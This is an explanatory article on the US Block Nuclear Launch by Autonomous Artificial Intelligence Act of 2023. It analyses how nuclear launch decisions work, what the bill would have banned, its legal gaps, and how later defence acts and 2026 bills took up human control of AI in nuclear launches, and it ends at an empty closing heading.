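# The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023 and the debate over it

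## How a US nuclear launch is decided, and why the bill was introduced

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023 was a bill in the US Congress to bar federal funding for nuclear launches by autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control". Its sponsors, including Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Ted Lieu of California, wanted this restriction written into law. Sceptics answered that Pentagon policy already kept a human involved in the decision.

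The two sides hardly differed on what the policy was. Markey's press release, published by the local news site Framingham Source, presented the bill as a way to "codify the Department's existing policy" and guard against future changes to it. The two sides disagreed over how much protection the policy needed, which depends on where in a launch a machine could replace a person and how easily officials could rewrite the rules against that.

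### From warning to launch

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The authority comes with the constitutional role of Commander in Chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a short briefing for members of Congress. The people, procedures, sensors and communications that inform the President's decision and carry it out are called nuclear command and control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear communications reports that, by some estimates, this apparatus includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is now replacing many of them.

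In an apparent attack, satellites and ground radars would detect the launches. Their warning must be "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring", a standard that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Software is already indispensable because people can make little sense of raw infrared and radar signals until a computer turns them into tracks and likely points of impact. Machine learning could go further by judging whether a signal comes from a missile, or by searching intelligence reports for signs of a coming attack.

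Officers then assess the warning. If the systems have identified an attack, or even just an anomaly, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and military advisers, who describe the threat and set out possible responses. The conference may have to be short, because a land-based missile from Russia can reach the United States in about half an hour. AI could serve here as decision support, meaning software that informs a human decision but does not make it. A program might estimate the size of the attack, rank the options or draft the briefing, and the President would then decide partly on the basis of its output.

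Under this procedure, only the President can order a launch. Advisers can argue against the order, but they must then transmit and implement it. Citing an earlier edition of the primer, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows nuclear policy, pointed out that the President needs no agreement from advisers or Congress. General John Hyten, who once headed Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, described his job as giving advice. The procedure does not let software give the order. That could happen only if someone built a system to fire based on its own reading of the sensors, or if a President gave software the authority in advance.

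After a launch order, the command system sends a coded message to missile crews, submarines and bombers. The crews check the codes to confirm that the order is genuine, then carry it out. Computers already relay the messages and hold the targeting data. The system must also "prevent unauthorized or accidental use", according to a Pentagon handbook that the Congressional Research Service cites, and the crews are part of that safeguard. Automating their work would remove the last people who might notice that something was wrong.

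If a President ordered a launch when no attack had been detected, for instance in a conventional war that was going badly, the process would skip the detection stage but still involve the briefing, the order and the crews who carry it out.

AI could therefore be used at almost any stage of a launch decision. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*, the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours limits on nuclear weapons, lists command, control, communications, planning and decision-making as areas where it could be used. A rule that required human control only over the President's order would still allow automation of the warning, the briefing and the crews' work.

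### The policy in force in April 2023

The Pentagon's stated policy covered more than the President's order. The Defense Department released the Nuclear Posture Review, an administration's published statement of nuclear policy, on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). In the review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use. This wording covers the warning and briefing that inform the President's decision, as well as the crews who execute it.

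A human is "in the loop" when a system cannot complete a critical action unless a person acts. A human "on the loop" can step in to stop a machine, but the machine does not need that person's consent to act. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) draws this distinction and points to a weakness in such pledges: the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations. The 2022 sentence does not specify which actions are "critical", so using a model to filter warning data might or might not count.

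Any administration can replace a posture review without a vote in Congress, but the second Trump administration has not formally done so. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 March 2026 that there would be no new posture review, and he praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The Pentagon chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead, so the 2022 document remains the most recent posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Colby said in August that the public will not see the result of the new review, in a recording obtained by the trade news site Breaking Defense (2026).

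The Trump administration restated the promise in May 2026, in its report to a conference of the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, it committed to keep a human in the loop in all cases "for informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use. The new version omits the earlier words "all actions critical to". It could be read as broader, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or as looser, because a single person somewhere in the chain might satisfy it. The commitment still stands in December 2026, and it still depends on the word of the administration in office.

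Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's general rule for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The version in force in April 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), was three months old. It requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. This is weaker than requiring a human in the loop, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the directive's phrase has lacked a clear definition.

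The directive mainly sets procedures. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service. The directive's policy section has no separate rule for nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Under the directive alone, an autonomous nuclear weapon would have faced a demanding review but no ban. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably would not cover software that sorts warning data or ranks a President's options.

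A senior Pentagon official can change the directive by signing a new version. Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012 as Deputy Secretary of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version in the same post. A President can also order a rewrite, as Trump did on 5 June 2026. His memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while preserving accountability under the constitutional chain of command.

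The 90 days ran out in early September. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, still showed the January 2023 text. No replacement has been found since, though one may exist. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn of the risks in "any rapid update". Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the danger if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

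That month, a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the 2023 text permits weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, provided they pass review and allow for "appropriate" human judgment.

The third statement of policy was the State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued on 16 February 2023. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* quotes it in its findings. According to the declaration, states should keep "human control and involvement" in every step critical to making or carrying out a decision about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had used nearly the same words in a joint paper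 in August 2022.

The word "should" made this a recommendation, and the State Department was free to revise it. In November 2023, the department published a new version for other governments to endorse. This version left out the nuclear sentence that the bill's drafters had quoted, which had been in the declaration for about nine months. Similar language returned in 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome of a summit on military AI in South Korea, which the United States endorsed.

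### The bill's record

The sponsors announced the bill in the last week of April 2023, while ChatGPT was drawing Congress's attention to AI in general. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* reported that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wrote to the heads of large technology companies on the same day about the security of their AI systems. Markey's release described the bill as following through on an earlier recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in the defence act for fiscal year 2019. The commission had recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

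Lieu introduced the House version, H.R. 2894, on 26 April 2023 with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. It went to the Committee on Armed Services and, for the parts within its remit, the Committee on Foreign Affairs. LegiScan (2023), a service that tracks legislation, lists 21 Democrats and 5 Republicans as sponsors. The Republicans besides Buck were Alexander Mooney of West Virginia, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Zachary Nunn of Iowa and Marcus Molinaro of New York.

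The bill had narrower support in the Senate. Markey introduced the companion bill, S. 1394, on 1 May 2023, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Democrats Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts co-sponsored it, along with Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. The American Institute of Physics (2023) lists no Republican sponsors in the Senate, so the sponsors' description of the bill as bipartisan was accurate only for the House.

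The bill did not pass, although some websites state that it did. The last action on either version was its referral to committee, and neither chamber voted on the bill. Both versions lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

Nobody appears to have reintroduced the bill since. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November 2026, describes proposals on nuclear risk before the current Congress, including a bill to put the State Department's risk reduction centre into law and two resolutions calling for talks with Russia and China. It does not mention Lieu and Markey's bill. The list is not presented as complete, and the report deals mostly with diplomacy between nuclear powers, so the omission is weak evidence by itself. By then, however, Congress had taken up the idea in the annual defence acts.

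## What the bill would have prohibited

H.R. 2894 has four sections, and only the last would have created a legal duty. Section 1 gives the short title. Section 2 lists nine findings, including the posture review's commitment to keep a human in the loop, a treaty rule against indiscriminate weapons and a warning that a large nuclear war would kill millions of people. Findings explain why Congress is acting, and a court might consult them to interpret an unclear passage, but they impose no legal duties.

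Section 3 is a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion. It declares that autonomous nuclear weapons outside meaningful human control cannot properly comply with the law of war, and that artificial intelligence should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The second statement comes closest to the rule the bill's title suggests, but it would have bound no one. Such provisions "have no force of law" even in an enacted bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016). They can still have some influence, because agencies watch them for signs that Congress may legislate and foreign governments read them as evidence of shifts in US policy.

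### The operative clause

Section 4 would have barred the government from spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to "select or engage targets" for a launch, using an autonomous weapons system outside meaningful human control. The Senate version is the same in substance.

The ban applied to "any fiscal year", so it would have lasted until Congress repealed it. It covered all federal money, including the budgets of agencies other than the Pentagon, and had no waiver. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, any of four senior officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the special review of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need, according to the Department of Defense.

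The ban in section 4 depends on whether a weapon can act without a person. The section does not use the words "artificial intelligence," which appear in the bill's title and in the sense of Congress. The ban could therefore cover a crude electronic trigger with no machine learning, but it would not cover a very advanced model that only advised the President.

Section 4 uses the definition of "autonomous weapons system" in Directive 3000.09 "as in effect on the date of the enactment". Under the 2023 edition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets without an operator once switched on. Had the bill become law, later Pentagon revisions to the directive would not have changed the meaning of the ban.

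Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the January 2023 directive dropped the word "human" before "operator", but defined an operator as "a person". If a later edition let software count as an operator, a rule tied to the current directive would weaken too. In the U.S. Congress print of S. 1394, the findings mistakenly cite the directive of November 2012 but give the 2023 wording. The mistake would have had no effect, because section 4 refers to whichever edition is in force at enactment.

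Fixing the definition would also have excluded later improvements. CSIS argued in 2026 that the Pentagon should update its definition so that a software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, counts as a weapon system in its own right. If the bill had already become law, that change would not have widened its ban. However, the definition may not have been completely fixed. The directive relies on the "current edition" of a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "weapon system", so officials might have been able to change part of the meaning by revising the dictionary.

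The borrowed definition also narrows the ban. Section 4 forbids the use of an autonomous system to "select or engage" targets, but under the directive a system is autonomous only if it can do both. The ban therefore does not cover software that selects targets and leaves the firing to people. A later bill in Congress, the *HALO Act* (2026), uses a broader definition that covers weapons able to "identify, select, or engage" targets without a human operator.

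### What counts as human control

The bill defines meaningful human control as human control of both the selection and engagement of targets and the "time, location, and manner of use". A person who chose the targets but let a machine decide when to fire would not have meaningful human control under this definition.

The two definitions are hard to reconcile. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human action, but it is exempt from the ban only if a human controls that selection and engagement. On a strict reading, section 4 would ban almost all weapons acting autonomously from nuclear launches.

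The word "can" is open to interpretation. A weapon with an autonomous mode might be allowed if its crew left that mode off and chose every target themselves. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some existing systems could operate with full autonomy, and only policy keeps them in a more limited role. The bill is less clear about weapons that act on their own while a person watches and can stop them. The directive classes these as autonomous, but the bill does not specify whether the power to override a weapon counts as "control".

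The bill does not specify which human must have control. It does not require control by the President or a trained operator, and it sets no minimum for how much the person must know or how long they must have to decide.

The section's heading refers to federal funds "to deploy" nuclear weapons with autonomous systems, but its text bans only spending "to use" such a system for a launch or for targeting. Courts generally follow the text over the heading when the text is clear. On that reading, the Pentagon could still have designed, tested and bought an autonomous launch system. It is less clear whether it could have paid to keep one switched on and ready to fire, because that might count as using it. The directive's senior review applies earlier, before formal development begins.

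### Five cases

The posture review's sentence is broader than section 4. It covers every "critical" step before and after the President's decision to start or end nuclear use, whether or not a weapon is involved. Section 4 would have had the advantage of being law, but it covers only launches and the targeting for them, and only when an autonomous weapons system is involved.

Five hypothetical cases show where the two rules differ. No court has interpreted the bill, so the results are readings of its text.

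| Case | Section 4 of the bill | Posture review sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect an attack, and a machine picks targets and fires | Banned | Conflicts with the promise |
| AI warns of an attack, and the President acts on the warning | Allowed | Requires a person in the loop if the step is "critical" |
| AI draws up a target list, and an officer approves it | Allowed | The officer's approval probably satisfies it |
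| Software relays a presidential order | Allowed, probably even without crews | Requires a person for any "critical" step |
| People set launch conditions in advance, and a machine carries them out | Unclear | Probably conflicts with the promise |

The bill would most clearly have prohibited automatic retaliation in which a machine selects the targets. The machine would engage them without further human action, and no person would control the time of the launch.

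The ban would not cover an AI attack warning, even if the warning were false and the President launched because of it. Warning software is not a weapon and does not engage targets. The posture review would not forbid the software either, but it would require a person to act before a critical warning could move up the chain of command.

The target list is also outside section 4, because the software cannot fire anything. The directive allows similar functions in a *semi-autonomous* weapon, which is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may point out possible targets and rank selected ones, as long as the operator decides what to strike. An officer who approved several hundred targets in a minute would still formally have made that decision.

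A launch passes the bill's test of human control if the President orders it and specifies the targets, time and manner of the attack, even if software relays the order. This is probably true even if the software sends the order straight to the missiles, without crews. Section 4 therefore does not protect the crews' role as a last check, whereas the posture review does if their work is "critical" to executing the decision. The ban would probably apply if the President chose only a broad option and the software picked the targets within it, because the software would then be selecting targets as well as engaging them.

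The bill is hardest to apply to preset launch conditions. Suppose planners load a fixed list of targets, and the President approves an instruction to fire if sensors record nuclear explosions in several American cities and all contact with the leadership is lost. People have selected every target, and the directive includes "timing of when to fire" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate. The system might therefore count as semi-autonomous, in which case section 4 would not apply to it.

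A good reply is that deciding whether to fire at all is more than a matter of timing, and that a person who set a condition months earlier does not control the time of use. The sponsors' stated aim also favours this stricter reading. But a defender of the machine could answer that people controlled the time by choosing the condition, and the bill has no rule on whether control must continue until the launch.

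### How a funding ban works

Under the Constitution, no money can leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. The Purpose Statute limits agencies to spending that money on the "objects for which the appropriations were made", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*. A funding prohibition bars officials from spending appropriated money on a particular purpose, however much they have available.

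The main law behind such bans is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend or commit more than the amount available. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, holds that the amount available for a forbidden purpose is zero, so any spending on it breaks the Act. According to GAO's *Antideficiency Act* (2009), an agency that violates the Act must immediately report the violation to the President and Congress, and the officials responsible face discipline, which can include suspension without pay or dismissal. In some cases they also face a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The agency's report should also describe its response, such as any discipline or referral to the Justice Department, according to *Antideficiency Act Background*, an archived GAO page.

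The bill contains no penalties, reporting duty, inspection scheme or right to sue, so enforcement would have depended on the general law. It is disputed whether the Antideficiency Act would have applied. In a 2007 opinion about light refreshments at Environmental Protection Agency conferences, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions executive agencies normally follow, concluded that the Act covers a spending ban only if Congress put the ban in the appropriation that supplied the money. Lieu and Markey's bill would have been a free-standing law, so on this view a breach would have been illegal but would not have triggered the Antideficiency Act's reports and penalties.

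GAO rejected that interpretation two years later. It argued that no money is available for a purpose that any statute forbids, and cited a 1990 Supreme Court opinion that supports this view. It also pointed to a ban on Pentagon spending on propaganda, which Congress had included in annual appropriations acts for years before making it permanent in 2008 through a defence authorization act. Under the Justice Department's interpretation, the permanent ban would have had less effect than the temporary ones, which GAO called absurd. GAO has the better argument, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Its lawyers had suggested that Congress could avoid the problem by writing the Act's penalties into the separate law, but the bill's drafters did not do so.

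A 2014 case shows that even when the Antideficiency Act clearly applies, a violation may be found only after the fact. Congress had barred the Pentagon from spending money to transfer prisoners from Guantánamo Bay unless it gave certain committees 30 days' notice. On 31 May, the Pentagon sent five detainees to Qatar in exchange for an American soldier held by the Taliban, and it notified Congress in writing only as the transfer took place. The ban was in that year's appropriations act, so the Justice Department's objection did not apply. Almost three months after the transfer, GAO's *Department of Defense* (2014) found that the department had unlawfully committed $988,400 and should report a violation of the Antideficiency Act.

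The Pentagon had answered that the transfer was lawful and that applying the ban to it was unconstitutional because doing so interfered with the President's duty to protect American lives. GAO declined to rule on that constitutional question. The courts may not settle such questions either. When another detainee challenged the notice law that year, a federal district court held that he lacked standing, the right to bring the case.

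A nuclear funding ban would have run into a similar constitutional dispute. Congress could probably end the production of nuclear weapons by refusing to pay for it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), but limits on a President's control of existing weapons raise unsettled questions about war powers. *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan, 2017) examined those questions when members of Congress were proposing to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons. Lieu and Markey's bill was milder, because it left the President free to order any launch that people controlled. It would still have ruled out one means of carrying out an order, and a President who wanted to use it could have made the same kind of argument the Pentagon made in 2014.

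## How the idea moved into the annual defence acts, 2023 to 2026

Without waiting for the committees to take up their bill, Lieu and Markey both tried within three months to attach its main idea to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy and authorizes defence spending. Congress treats the NDAA as one of the few bills it must pass each year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026), so proposals that would stall on their own can become law as part of it.

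### The amendments of 2023

Lieu began at the end of June 2023 with an amendment to the House version of the act for fiscal year (FY) 2024. Under *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), the Secretary of Defense "shall ensure" that any nuclear launch requires meaningful human control. Lieu kept the bill's definition of meaningful human control but left out its references to autonomous weapons and federal money.

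Both omissions made the rule broader. Section 4 of the 2023 bill applied only to autonomous weapons, so it might not have covered a machine with preset targets and launch conditions. The amendment covered every nuclear launch, and such a machine would have failed its test unless a human controlled the time of use. The Secretary would also have had to make sure that the launch system required human control, which is a matter of design and procedure, whereas Section 4 only barred spending on use.

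Fox News listed the Republicans Juan Ciscomani and Zachary Nunn as backers of the amendment, along with four Democrats besides Lieu. The amendment competed with more than 1,300 other proposed amendments for a vote on the House floor. One of these, from Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, would have required the Pentagon to follow the State Department's declaration of February 2023, including its sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

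On 10 July, Lieu submitted a revised amendment that kept the Secretary's duty but dropped the definition of "meaningful human control". It is unclear why. A shorter text may have been easier for other members to accept, but it would have left the Pentagon to decide what the phrase meant. The department's directive calls for human "judgment", which does not require manual control of a weapon, according to a Congressional Research Service analyst whom Basumallik and colleagues cite. Pentagon lawyers could have argued that the amendment, without a definition, required no more than the directive did.

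Markey filed more than a dozen amendments to the Senate's version in the same week, according to Fox News (2023). One, based on the bill, would have prohibited using AI in nuclear launch decisions.

In September, Lieu turned to the Pentagon's annual funding bill. His *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023) would have barred the use of "funds made available by this Act" to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Because the ban would have been part of an appropriations act, it would have avoided the Justice Department's objection to free-standing spending bans, and a breach would clearly have violated the Antideficiency Act. But it covered only that act's money, so Congress would have had to renew it each year. It also did not define human control.

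None of these proposals became law. When President Biden signed the next year's NDAA in December 2024, the advocacy group Encode said that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems". It is less clear how far each amendment got, and no explanation from the House and Senate negotiators has been found. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the final FY2024 act did require the Pentagon to brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. Congress would therefore learn of a weaker policy only after it had taken effect.

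### Section 1638

Congress first legislated on AI and nuclear weapons in Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA. The section is labelled a "sense of Congress" in its heading, but it also contains a statement of policy, which has a different legal status.

The sense of Congress is mostly favourable to AI. It says AI could help secure communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient, and model how warheads work. It also calls for "particular care" that these tools do not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. Like section 3 of the 2023 bill, it is a non-binding opinion.

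The second part declares it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards include the way weapons function, the checks that confirm an order is genuine, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

That last principle covers the work of the missile crews, which the 2023 bill did not protect. Under Section 1638, human action in carrying out the order is a safeguard in itself. However, the section is based on the assumption that the President makes the decision, and it has no rule for a President who lets a machine make it.

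"Should not compromise" is also much weaker than a prohibition. A ban on using AI to launch a weapon forbids a particular act, so officials and auditors can tell what would violate it. Section 1638 depends on a judgment about whether an AI system has damaged the "integrity" of the safeguards, a term the section does not define. The Pentagon could automate part of the crews' work and argue that the safeguards were as sound as before. Even if that argument was poor, the section would do little to stop it, because it gives no official a duty, withholds no money and requires no report.

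The statute does have one advantage over the Nuclear Posture Review, which a new administration can replace without Congress. A President who wanted a different policy would have to ignore the statute or persuade Congress to change it.

Encode made a stronger claim in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, announcing that the law ensured final authorization would remain "firmly under human control". The law's statement of what AI "should not" do cannot ensure that.

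Encode also said it had "helped develop key aspects" of the section, working with the offices of both armed services committees and leading a coalition of former officials, AI safety researchers and arms control experts. It named Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs as champions of the measure in Congress. Encode did not say in its announcement who drafted which words. The final text has little in common with Lieu's earlier amendments, since it contains neither the phrase "meaningful human control" nor a ban. The sponsors and Encode may have persuaded the committees to address the subject without getting the wording they wanted.

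### The FY2026 act

The next NDAA, which Congress passed in December 2025, seems to have added nothing on nuclear launches. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, and none of those they discuss concerns nuclear use. Their survey covers the act's major AI provisions, so they would almost certainly have included a ban on AI launches, though they could have left out a minor clause.

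Some of the act's general rules could still affect nuclear systems. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and explain why. If officials skipped the review of an autonomous nuclear weapon under the directive's exception for urgent military need, Congress would again find out after the decision.

Section 1535 creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for much more advanced AI. Its report to Congress, due on 31 January 2027, must include a strategy with guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year to count as major. A specialized program for nuclear warning or planning might have too few users to qualify.

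### New bills in 2026

Congress returned to outright bans after the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over contract terms in February 2026. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the AI Guardrails Act. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for three purposes, the first being to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide".

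Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further on 2 June with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Her bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute a launch or detonation. Unlike section 4 of the 2023 bill, the ban on target selection would apply even if a person fired the weapon. The ban on execution could prevent AI from replacing the missile crews.

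Gillibrand's bill also addresses a gap in the 2023 definition, which set no minimum for what the person in control had to know. For each approved high-risk use of AI, the bill would require an accountable person or chain of people to have sufficient training, access where feasible to the information behind important outputs, and the "practical ability" to stop the system.

The bill is inconsistent about nuclear targeting. Its list of "high-consequence" uses, which a senior official could approve after testing and legal review, includes nuclear uses that a later section prohibits. It also allows AI to support "analysis, prioritization, recommendations" in general, so it is unclear whether a program could suggest nuclear targets for an officer to choose from. A court would probably enforce the specific ban, but removing nuclear target selection and launch from the list would have avoided the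 conflict.

Other bills dealt mainly with conventional weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would make a designated commander responsible for each use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed rules on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Beyer, a sponsor of the 2023 bill, followed in July with a House bill on lethal force.

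### The Senate committee's ban

The proposal that advanced furthest was the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which two senior Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, introduced on 8 June. According to Senator Coons's office, it followed attempts by the Pentagon to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards. Most of the bill concerns the testing and approval of autonomous weapons and military AI. The bill also makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of both under human oversight.

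Its nuclear rule is one item in a list of prohibitions. The Secretary of Defense "may not use autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon. Because the wording includes "autonomy", the ban could cover a simple automatic trigger as well as a system based on machine learning.

The rule's one exception, "Except as may be provided in another statute", mainly makes clear that the ban gives way to any other statute that permits an AI launch system. Congress could override the ban with a later act even without this exception. The exception does not let the Pentagon waive the ban on its own.

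The bill is more flexible about other autonomous weapons. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quoted a memo describing human oversight and manual override as requirements "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The bill lets the Secretary exempt a weapon from continuous monitoring if it proves safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objects within 30 days. That exemption does not apply to the bill's prohibitions, so even a very reliable machine could not make the nuclear decision.

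The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the FY2027 NDAA two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill. This was a change from 2023, when Markey's bill had no Republican sponsor in the Senate. Section 1647 of the bill the committee reported, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has the same heading as the main section of the Coons-Reed bill.

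The committee's version, as the association quotes it, prohibits the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It adds "detonation" to the Coons-Reed text. The association calls the ban categorical and mentions no exception, but its description is too brief to show whether the committee kept the clause about other statutes.

The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting. The committee's ban covers only the "decision to initiate" a launch, so AI could still warn of an attack, recommend a response, choose targets within a strike the President had ordered, or transmit the order. The 2023 bill would probably have prohibited AI from choosing those targets if the same system also fired the weapons.

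Like the 2023 bill, the ban is unclear about whether a machine may launch once conditions set in advance are met, because its designers could argue that people made the decision when they chose the conditions. The better reading is that the machine makes the decision to initiate a launch when it judges that the conditions have been met. The committee could have removed the doubt by requiring a human decision at the time of launch.

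The Coons-Reed ban may also leave a gap because it applies to the Secretary of Defense, while only the President can order a launch. A President who delegated the decision to software could argue that the law restricted only the Secretary. The ban would still be a serious obstacle, because the President would need the Pentagon to build and run an automatic system.

The committee's broader rules would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, and to record how they selected targets. The rules would also create a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems worked as expected, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

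The main texts compare as follows. "Binding" means that the text creates a legal duty or prohibition, or would do so if enacted.

| Text | Key words | What it covers | Defines human control? | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill, section 4 | No funds "may be obligated or expended" | Launches and related targeting by autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Lieu's NDAA amendment, June 2023 | "shall ensure" | Any nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Revised in July |
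| Lieu's revised amendment, July 2023 | "shall ensure" | Any nuclear launch | No | Yes | Not enacted |
| Lieu's spending amendment, September 2023 | No funds "may be used" | Any nuclear launch using money from that act | No | Yes | Not enacted |
| Section 1638, FY2025 NDAA | "should not compromise" | Effects of AI on nuclear safeguards | No | No | Law since December 2024 |
| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | "may not" | AI for nuclear target selection, launch or detonation | No, but sets duties for accountable humans | Yes | Sent to committee |
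| Coons-Reed bill, June 2026 | "may not use" | AI or autonomy for the decision to launch | No | Yes | Largely absorbed into the Senate NDAA |
| Senate committee's FY2027 NDAA | A prohibition | AI or autonomy for the decision to launch or detonate | No, but sets oversight rules for autonomous weapons | Yes | Pending |

### Where the FY2027 act stands

The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9. Gillibrand, Kelly and Slotkin, who had each proposed limits on military AI, were among the nine Democrats who voted against it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). They were voting on the whole defence bill, which also authorized new nuclear weapons, so their votes do not show what they thought of the AI ban.

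The House armed services committee approved the House version, H.R. 8800, on 4 June, Roll Call (2026) reported. The committee's text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require it to "preserve existing human command responsibility" for the use of force. Basumallik and colleagues found the Senate committee's rules much more detailed. They do not discuss a nuclear ban in either version, so their comparison does not show whether the House bill contains one.

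Disputes unrelated to AI then held up both bills. In mid-July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version because of the war in Iran. The vote to take it up was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed, also because of the war, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Republicans had also arranged to attach a contentious voting bill, the SAVE America Act, before sending the House version to the Senate. On 23 July, the Senate withdrew the motion to take up its own version, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service.

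The two versions were still separate in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to put AI guardrails in the final act. No later agreement or signed act has been found, so the Senate committee's nuclear ban appears to be only a proposal as of early December 2026.

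Negotiators could still include the ban in the final text or remove it late in the process. In 2025, for example, they dropped a proposal to override state AI laws shortly before the NDAA passed. If Congress does not finish the FY2027 act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again. Section 1638 would remain in force either way.

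## Whether a law was needed: the arguments for and against

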